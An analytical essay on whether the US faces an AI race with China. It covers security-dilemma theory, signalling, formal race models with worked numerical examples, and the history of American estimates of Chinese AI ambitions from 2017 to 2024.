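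The spiral and deterrence models lead to opposite policies. Under the spiral model, a state should reassure a frightened rival because threats make it more dangerous, whereas under the deterrence model, a state should threaten a greedy rival because reassurance makes it more dangerous. The same evidence can support either policy. If a rival builds missiles after the United States does, a believer in the spiral model sees fear and recommends restraint, while a believer in the deterrence model sees ambition and recommends building faster. Whichever policy the government chooses, it can take a bad result as proof that it has not gone far enough.

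Jervis thought neither model was generally true, and he warned that people who understand spirals may see them where none exist. The British had concluded that the First World War grew partly out of needless fear, so they were inclined to treat Hitler as having limited grievances. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lecture notes by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, sets out conditions for choosing between threats and concessions. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when what it wants would help it take more later. The last condition is worrying for AI, because chips can help a country build systems that speed up its next round of AI development.

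A government may not be able to apply these tests. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma*, points out that hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile act. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Western leaders concluded that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Soviet records now suggest that he approved the invasion only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but no available arrangement would make both feel safe. Making concessions to a state that nothing can reassure may be as useless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

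### Telling offence from defence

In his 1978 article, Jervis examines what makes the security dilemma better or worse. He starts from the Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters will catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter may still leave for fear that someone else will.

A hunter needs more trust in the other when being let down would be worse. Suppose two hunters each score sharing the stag as 4, catching a rabbit while the other waits for the stag as 3, both chasing rabbits as 2 and waiting alone as 1. If a hunter thinks the other will wait with probability t, waiting is worth 4t + (1 − t) on average and chasing rabbits is worth 3t + 2(1 − t). Waiting is better when t is above one half. If waiting alone means starvation and scores −7, and the other scores stay the same, waiting is better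 only when t is above nine-tenths.

Jervis sees the American argument over the hydrogen bomb in the same way. Opponents of the bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead and so could wait, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. The two sides could have agreed about Stalin and still reached different conclusions.

Analysts can also bias the answer by leaving out an option. A 1903 British army memo compared what would happen if Britain built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia did, and if both did. It recommended that Britain build one. Jervis noticed that the memo left out the case in which neither country did.

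The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when states cannot tell whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself. Jervis combined these conditions into four "worlds".

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even states that want only security behave like aggressors | A milder dilemma: states can afford to react slowly |
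| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; offensive weapons give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis placed most of history in the top right, because fortified positions are hard to attack but the armies holding them can also advance. The European powers before 1914 behaved as though they were in the top left. Their generals wrongly believed that attack had a great advantage, as trench warfare soon showed, and that belief was enough to bring about the worst case.

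When offence and defence look different, a state can protect itself without alarming others, and they can infer something about its aims from the weapons it chooses. Jervis's best example is the missile submarine. Its missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and it could not easily find the other side's submarines, so either side could build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

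But the distinction is often unclear in practice. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover the battlefield. The Israelis had missed this, among other things, and were waiting for Egypt to get long-range bombers, an obviously offensive weapon, while it prepared its attack.

AI seems to belong in the top row of Jervis's table, because outsiders can hardly tell what a data centre is for. It belongs on the left if AGI gives a decisive advantage, and on the right if followers can catch up.

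### How a state can prove that it wants only security

Jervis's first version of the spiral allows that wiser leaders could avoid it by understanding how they look to others. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* identifies a kind in which leaders fully understand this but arm anyway because they see no safer choice. Andrew Kydd modeled the problem mathematically in a 1997 article and in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. His states reason correctly from what they see, but neither side knows whether the other is greedy or wants only security, and each knows that the other has the same doubt.

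Fear can grow without any error, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that its rival is greedy. Greedy states always arm, and states that want only security arm half the time, as a precaution. If the rival arms, the chance that it is greedy rises from one half to two-thirds (0.5 ÷ 0.75). The observer has allowed for innocent motives and is still right to be more afraid. If the rival does not arm, the observer no longer needs to fear it, because a greedy state would have armed.

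Restraint is convincing here because a greedy state would lose too much by showing it. Kydd calls such an act a costly signal. Suppose a country can gain its neighbour's trust, worth 10 to it, by disbanding half its tanks. If it wants only security, the protection it gives up is worth 4, so it gains by disbanding them. If it is planning an invasion, losing the tanks would set it back 15, so it keeps them. The neighbour can tell which kind of country it faces by watching whether it disbands the tanks.

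Signals fail for several reasons. If a greedy state would lose only 8 by making the cut, it would make the cut too, and the neighbour would learn nothing. If a peaceful but exposed state would lose 12, it would not dare to make the cut. A greedy state may also accept a large loss now for a larger gain later, and in the example it would give up the tanks if the neighbour's trust were worth 20 to it. This last failure is the hardest to rule out with AGI, because a government that expected a decisive advantage could make almost any smaller concession in bad faith and still expect to gain. The rival also has to see the whole sacrifice, so a country that opened one data centre to inspectors would prove little if it might have another.

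Words alone can sometimes convince another state too. In 1876 Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia fought Austria-Hungary, and Bismarck replied that Germany would not let Austria be crushed. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes how Russia expected Germany to support Austria from then on, although sending the message had required no sacrifice. Such a message can be believable because it may damage a friendship the speaker wants to keep.

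### Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions

Kydd's main example of successful reassurance is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. He agreed in 1987 to destroy many more medium-range missiles than the Americans would, withdrew from Afghanistan, announced in December 1988 that he would cut 500,000 troops, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. A Soviet Union bent on expansion would have been very unlikely to do all this, so Americans had good reason to revise their opinion of Soviet intentions.

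Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses archival records to study the basis for British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Carter and Reagan. Leaders relied on vivid evidence, especially their own impressions from meetings, and interpreted the rest in light of what they already believed. Intelligence agencies relied on what they were trained to count, which was mostly weapons. *When Is Deterrence Necessary* (Schaub 2009) similarly describes Cold War estimates of intent as analyses of capability combined with worst cases.

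Costly signals mattered less than Kydd's theory implies. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev largely through their summit meetings. In Moscow in May 1988, half a year before the troop cuts, he said his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another time. American intelligence agencies focused on Soviet forces, which had changed much less, and were slower to change their view. But personal impressions can mislead. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing he could rely on Hitler's word.

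Three cases, all involving democracies assessing a dictatorship, cannot prove a general rule. If the pattern holds for AI, American agencies will probably judge China's aims by its chips and data centres, while presidents will judge them by how Xi Jinping comes across in meetings. The agencies and the president could disagree for years without either learning what China is trying to build.

Sebastian Rosato thinks neither method can work. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he argues that a great power can hardly ever be confident that another means well. The direct evidence is in the minds of a few leaders, who have strong reasons to keep it secret. Indirect evidence, such as speeches, treaties and arms purchases, is unreliable because a state with hostile plans could often produce the same evidence. Intentions can also change. Rosato re-examines relationships that other scholars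 regard as trusting, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War, and finds that the governments remained unsure of each other and kept competing.

Gorbachev is a hard case for Rosato. He can point out that the next president, George H. W. Bush, began in 1989 with a long review of Soviet policy because his advisers still suspected a trick. But Washington was plainly less afraid of Moscow by then than it had been in 1983, and rightly so. Rosato and Kydd differ partly over how much certainty a state needs. Rosato asks whether it can be confident that its rival is benign, which it usually can't, while Kydd asks only whether it can learn enough to change its policy. A government that lowered its estimate of the chance that China was racing from 60 per cent to 20 per cent would still be uncertain, but it might sensibly change its policy.

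Rosato's doubts also apply to alarming conclusions. If outsiders cannot rule out that China wants to race for AGI, they will often struggle to confirm it as well.

### A worked example

A government that cannot be sure can still compare how bad each possible mistake would be. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, uses this comparison to study an analyst's choice between raising the alarm and waiting. The example below applies it to AI. Its numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

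A government can hold its present pace, accelerate, or hedge by preparing to accelerate without yet doing so. The table gives its losses.

| Policy | Rival is racing | Rival is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 90 | 0 |
| Hedge | 50 | 12 |
| Accelerate | 40 | 10, or 40 if this provokes the rival into racing |

Hedging costs slightly more than accelerating against a calm rival that stays calm. One could suppose that acceleration at least produces some useful technology.

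Let p be the probability that the rival is already racing, and q the probability that acceleration provokes a rival that is not. The expected losses are:

- Hold: 90p
- Hedge: 50p + 12(1 − p), or 12 + 38p
- Accelerate: 40p + (1 − p)(10 + 30q)

Accelerating beats holding when 90p is greater than 40p + (1 − p)(10 + 30q), or equivalently when p is greater than (10 + 30q) ÷ (60 + 30q). The threshold is 1/6 if acceleration never provokes the rival (q = 0), 1/3 if it does so half the time (q = 0.5), and 4/9 if it always does (q = 1). A believer in the spiral model therefore needs much stronger evidence before accelerating than someone who thinks the rival will not react. But even at q = 1 the threshold is below one half, because a surprise is so much worse than anything else in the table.

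Hedging has a lower expected loss than holding when 12 + 38p is less than 90p, so when p is above 12/52, or about 0.23. At q = 0.5, the expected loss from accelerating is 25 + 15p, and hedging has a lower one when p is below 13/23, or about 0.57. Hedging is therefore the best of the three options when p is between about 0.23 and 0.57.

| Chance that the rival is racing (q = 0.5) | Hold | Hedge | Accelerate | Lowest loss |
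|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 15.8 | 26.5 | Hold |
| 40% | 36.0 | 27.2 | 31.0 | Hedge |
| 70% | 63.0 | 38.6 | 35.5 | Accelerate |

If one analyst put the chance that China is racing at 25 per cent and another put it at 55 per cent, they would disagree sharply but still choose the same policy. This partly answers Rosato, since a rough estimate may be enough, though not near the thresholds. Hedging is also not always worthwhile, because if q is below 1/6, either holding or accelerating is at least as good as hedging at every value of p.

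The result depends heavily on the loss of 90 assigned to holding against a racing rival. Someone who doubts that AGI gives a decisive advantage might put that loss at 60. At q = 0.5, holding would then be best until p reached about 0.55, and hedging would be best only between there and 0.57. People who seem to disagree about China's intentions may actually disagree about the size of this loss.

The example also assumes that hedging never alarms the rival. Jervis would ask whether the rival could tell a hedge from the start of a race. If hedging can also provoke a calm rival into racing, raising the loss from 12 to 50, then once the chance of provocation exceeds about one in five, there is no value of p at which hedging is the best choice. Hedging is therefore most valuable when the rival can recognise it as a hedge.

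The example also favours holding because it leaves out the deterrence model. Acceleration can provoke the rival, as in the spiral model, but restraint can never tempt it. Suppose there were a one-in-ten chance that a calm rival would see the government holding back and decide to race, causing a loss of 90. Hedging would then beat holding once p was above about 0.07, instead of 0.23. Very little is known about either reaction, and small changes in the assumptions about both can change the answer a lot.

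The example also leaves out the rival's own choices and fears. It treats the rival's ambition as all or nothing, although a real government might want AGI only a little, or only if it were cheap. The government in the example chooses once and can't change course if it learns more. The table counts only that government's losses, so it has no separate entry for an accident that harms both countries. In formal models of AI races, both sides choose and react to what they learn about each other, so better information can be dangerous as well as useful.

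## 2013 to 2026: models of whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Since 2013, researchers have built several mathematical models of AI races in which both sides make decisions. Their best-known result is that knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to report this result. It came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal published it in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and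 otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The letter e stands for enmity, so at e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

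s = µ/(en), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, because otherwise they will probably lose. With two teams, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to a limit of 1.

If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than that margin. At an enmity of e = 1, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so it will overtake if it can do so with any safety left. The leader prevents this by cutting its own safety level to equal the margin, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At lower enmity, the leader's safety level is the margin divided by e, up to 1.

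The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

With strong enmity, the race becomes more dangerous each time the teams learn more. With weaker enmity and teams of similar ability, sharing what they know is safer than keeping it private. Complete ignorance is always safest, but a government can hardly choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state, because nobody knew which approaches would work. Developers now have a much better idea of what they will gain from more chips, so the useful comparison is between private and shared knowledge, and in the model neither is always safer.

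The teams in the model also never hold false beliefs about their rivals. A team may not know a rival's capability, but it knows the range it comes from, so the model compares knowing a rival's position with being uncertain about it in a well-calibrated way. The leader's rule still gives some idea of what an error would do. If e = 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead, it sets its safety at 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent even though its rival could never have caught up.

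If the leader is 0.2 ahead but believes it is 0.8 ahead, it sets its safety at 0.8, and a rival that knows the truth can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6. The leader loses a race it could have won, but the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the leader had judged the rival correctly. In this model, over-estimating a rival's capability endangers everyone, while under-estimating it mainly hurts the state that makes the mistake.

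### When luck also decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin, though research is rarely so predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that model but lets the state with the lower score sometimes win. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 per cent of the time if m = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time if m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

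Disclosure can make the race safer or more dangerous. If two states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to take risks and the leader can be more careful. If they discover that they are almost level, they may cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends mainly on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9. Below about m = 6, the race is safer if both capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own, and above that it is more dangerous. At m = 6, a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 per cent of the time, so disclosure does harm only when a modest lead almost ensures a win. Different values of µ and enmity would change this threshold.

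The reason is easiest to see with two states that know they are exactly equal. Cutting safety by 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points if m = 2, and by about 23 points if m = 10. Each state balances this gain against the extra risk by choosing a safety level of 2/(em), capped at 1. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is then zero for m = 2, 60 per cent for m = 5 and 80 per cent for m = 10. When capabilities are public, close races are the main danger, and they become much safer as m falls and luck matters more. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mostly from weak states that gamble and win, and these states respond more slowly to a fall in m.

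So the same disclosure could help early in a race and hurt near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and extra effort brought an uncertain advantage. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that hype can be harmful by itself, because a state that wrongly believes the race is decisive will cut safety for very little gain.

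Their four historical illustrations are less convincing than the mathematics. They class the missile race of the 1950s as a dangerous race with private information and a large gap, and suggest that it might not have happened if Moscow had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. But the United States led that race and thought it was behind, and the model doesn't cover such false beliefs because every state in it knows the true odds. Another illustration is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most of its members never tried to build a bomb, and the model assumes that both states are racing from the start.

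### The RAND games: whether to speed up at all

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of catastrophe.

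The countries choose without seeing each other's decision, but they agree about all the payoffs and risks. A country that accelerates against a slower rival gains an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B) but bears a cost c. If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, in which each country wants to match the other's choice.

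Suppose, with invented numbers, that A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, so the gain from accelerating is 1.8 before the cost. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, c = 1 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Accelerate, c = 1 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Baseline, c = 3 | 7 | 2.2 |
| Accelerate, c = 3 | 5.8 | 4 |

At c = 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever it expects its rival to do. At c = 3, it does better by staying at baseline if it thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same (1.8 ÷ 3). Beliefs about a rival's restraint therefore matter only once both sides take the dangers seriously enough. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this is already the case for superintelligence. It calls the contest a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's Stag Hunt.

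A bigger shared danger, a smaller prize for being first or a smaller advantage from speed would all move the game towards cooperation. Cooperation can also be easier in a second version, where the countries choose in repeated rounds until AGI arrives and collect returns from ordinary AI meanwhile. If c = 1, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and each country sticks to one pace, both could stay at baseline, provided this earned them about 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone. It is not obvious why slower development would earn more, since speed usually brings products to market sooner. The countries could also agree that any acceleration would end the deal for good. Abraham and colleagues note that this threat works only if each can detect what the other is doing.

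A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can cooperate or sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever it expects its rival to do, so both sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, and finds that each makes the contest less stable.

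The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. One likely explanation is that a threat to retaliate later does little to deter a country that hopes to win outright before then. In Root's analysis, cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

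*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how large such a danger must be before states pause rather than race to superintelligence. In this model, a catastrophe can be many times as bad as a safe win is good, which *Racing to the Precipice* does not allow. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. Both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Roussel and colleagues also conjecture that states would pause more readily if they were unsure who was ahead, but they have not modelled this.

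Nobody can measure c, m or µ for AI, so none of these models can predict how likely a disaster is. They can help show which disagreements matter. For example, two officials may disagree about disclosure because they disagree about how much a small lead is worth.

### If the rival may not be in the race

Except in the models that let states pause or hold their pace, both sides are assumed to be racing, and even a country at baseline is trying to build AGI. Where these models include a hidden fact, it is how capable the rival is. The dispute about China, however, is largely about its ambition, so someone could accept every published estimate of China's chips and still agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh that China is not racing to AGI.

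The advice can reverse when a country is unsure whether its rival is racing at all. If inspectors told Washington that China had as much computing power as the United States, Armstrong's model and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues both imply that, in a decisive race, each side would cut safety sharply. But if China were using its chips to run factories and hospitals, the United States would have no competitor, and its best safety level in either model would be 1. Accurate information about capability could therefore make the situation more dangerous if Washington took it as evidence of ambition.

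Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take entry into the race as given, and suggest a model in which some states would sensibly stay out. Adapting the RAND game shows what this changes. In the adapted game, the payoffs are the same, but the rival is either absent from the race or accelerating. If it is absent, the other country will get AGI first at either pace, so accelerating only adds the cost c. Baseline is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival is absent exceeds 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + c).

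| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed chance that a competing rival will stay at baseline | None is high enough | 60% |
| Needed chance that the rival is absent | 64% | 37.5% |

At c = 1, 64 per cent confidence that the rival was not competing would be enough to justify restraint. A firm promise from a competing rival to go slowly would not justify it, because a slow rival might still get AGI first. If acceleration had an even chance of bringing an absent rival into the race, the confidence needed would fall to about 42 per cent. It would rise again if restraint might tempt the rival to enter, as in the deterrence model.

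Abraham and colleagues mention that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. In their terms, a country that is good at using other people's technology has a high B. If China's B were 9 instead of 4, and the United States held its pace, China would gain only 0.3 by accelerating and lose 1 from the added danger. If the United States accelerated, both countries would face that danger anyway, so China would gain 0.3 by joining a race it would not have started. This result assumes that a second accelerating country adds no further danger. If it did, China might do better to stay out and buy or copy the results.

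### Whether the rival would ever stop

Several newer models come closer to the question of ambition. Like Kydd's work, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats intentions as what is unknown. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival must decide whether to attack first. The rival knows who will win and is unsure only whether the winner would use its advantage to override the rival's sovereignty.

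Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a rival that might never stop. Their model has two companies, but they note that it may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. Each company advances at the same speed until it chooses to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits. If each company sees at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. A company is willing to stop first because it knows its rival will see this and follow.

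The outcome changes when each company suspects that the other may keep racing whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh look at the case where each would stop immediately if the other did. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Overestimating a rival's determination could therefore be enough to cause a catastrophe that neither side wanted.

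In this model, even a direct improvement in transparency can backfire, so the reduction in dangerous ambiguity that Sarah Kreps has argued a faster race would bring might not make the race safer. At middling levels of trust, when detection gets somewhat faster, each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Both may then wait, and the outcome in which they stop together disappears. It returns only when detection becomes fast enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a related problem with models that companies have built but not released. The longer such a model stays hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build by secretly breaking a deal to slow down, and the more tempting it is to do so.

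## 2017 to January 2025: how American estimates of China were formed

Outside the models, Washington had to estimate China's determination from evidence. Between 2017 and early 2025, it drew on a Chinese government plan, a few American reports and essays, and the sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### China's 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the goals are to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, to lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. By then the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, roughly $150 billion at the time.

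An American official looking for a threat could find one in this plan. The State Council called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, wanted a "first-mover advantage", and told civilian and military researchers to share their work. But it also admitted that China lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It mostly let companies choose which technologies to pursue, and it described uses in farming, hospitals, courts and elderly care in far more detail than weapons. It justified the plan partly on the grounds that the major developed countries already had AI strategies; the United States had published one in October 2016.

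The phrase "artificial general intelligence" does not appear in the English translation of the plan. The closest passage is about combining human and machine intelligence, and describes a hope for systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The translation also lists models of "common AI" as a research topic, where the Chinese original has 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. One ambiguous item in a long list of research topics is weak evidence that a state is determined to build AGI, though it suggests that some of the scientists who advised on the plan were interested in the subject.

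Garrison Lovely argues in Obsolete that the industry targets also suggest the Chinese government did not expect AGI by 2030. He puts the 2030 target at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. That is not far above a commercial forecast of $155 billion for China's AI market that year, and below the same forecast's $224 billion for the United States. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per head in a single year, so a government expecting it by 2030 would surely have set a higher target. This seems right about 2017, but it is weaker evidence about later years, because the planners were writing before large language models existed and could later revise their expectations.

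The Chinese state was also partly following its own companies. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology firms had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

Some Americans nonetheless took the plan as the start of a new technological contest, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to this moment. It also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. Nothing in the State Council's plan resembles such a project, and one official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales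 pitch.

### The 2021 commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In the opening letter of its 2021 final report, Schmidt and the vice chair called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and wrote that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans".

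NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* concluded that the American government was neither organising nor investing to win against "a committed competitor". The commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. But it did not want a complete break with China. The South China Morning Post quotes its view that the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or "severing all technology commerce".

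These judgements were about AI in general. China's government had announced a plan to lead the field, so the commission had good evidence that China wanted to do so. But leading in AI is a much broader goal than building AGI first, and a country could achieve it with better factories, cameras and drones. Later writers often cited the plan as evidence of a race to AGI, but it does not support that claim.

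### The reasoning behind the chip controls

Until 2022, American restrictions on Chinese technology had mostly targeted particular companies, such as the telecoms firm Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to all of China. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the aim as limiting China's access to the hardware that frontier AI needs.

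The controls exploited a bottleneck. American companies design the best AI chips, and nobody can manufacture them without machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. A government that controls the bottleneck can slow a rival without finding its laboratories or understanding its software.

Officials publicly justified the controls by what China might do with the chips, including designing nuclear weapons, improving its military planning and watching its own citizens. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

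Some of the people behind the controls also had AGI in mind. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, says a small group who had worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and later in the White House did much of the groundwork. They included Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny. Matheny had also worked for the 2021 commission and, earlier, at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and colleagues wrote *Racing to the Precipice*.

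ChatGPT appeared almost eight weeks after the controls, and concern about AGI then spread among senior officials. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular with them: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. In January 2025, two Axios journalists who had interviewed Biden's senior officials on background reported that these officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but said in private that nothing mattered as much as keeping China from getting ahead (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

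The chip controls did not depend on any estimate of what China wanted. If advanced chips help with nuclear weapons, military planning and AGI, an official can favour denying them to China without knowing which of these matters most to Beijing. This is useful because ambition is so hard to observe, but it also makes the controls weak evidence of what officials believed. People who later defended the controls as a way to win the race to AGI were giving them a narrower purpose than the one announced in 2022.

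### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that many people in Washington read. It contains the fullest version of the argument that the United States must race China to AGI.

Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and its GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright high-school student. Developers had made this progress by using more computing power and using it more efficiently, and he expected a similar jump by 2027. AI systems would then be able to do the work of AI researchers, and hundreds of millions of copies might compress a decade of progress into a year. He argued that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

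He predicted that China's leaders would take AGI seriously as its power became obvious, but did not claim that China was already racing. He argued that they could then catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the Americans, and by stealing the key algorithms and finished models from American companies, whose security he thought very poor. He therefore wanted immediate protection of the companies' secrets, a huge expansion of American computing and electricity, and eventually a government project to build superintelligence. He also argued that a comfortable lead would make the world safer, because a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let a country slow down at the dangerous moment. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves in much the same way.

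Aschenbrenner's argument is harder to refute than the claim that China is racing today, because he could accept that Beijing had no AGI programme in 2024. He feared a mistake like McNamara's in 1965, when McNamara thought a small Soviet missile force was likely to stay small.

But the prediction also has a serious weakness, because a large, public American drive for superintelligence is one of the things most likely to alert Beijing to the technology's importance, and so could make the forecast come true. Aschenbrenner thought the technology's own success would alert Beijing whatever Washington did. That is possible, but the trends in his essay can't establish it.

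Aschenbrenner also founded an investment fund soon afterwards. By 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres, so he stood to gain if others accepted his argument. This financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not by itself justify rejecting it.

### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI program. Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. He found nothing to support Helberg's statement to Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

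The commission did offer evidence about capability. It judged the two countries "neck and neck" across emerging technologies, with different leaders in different fields, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. *The New Cold War* (Snider, 2024) likewise says the commission's case was that China was catching up in AI. The commission also said China wanted to make its AI industry robust against American restrictions. A country might do all of this whether it was racing for AGI or had no interest in it.

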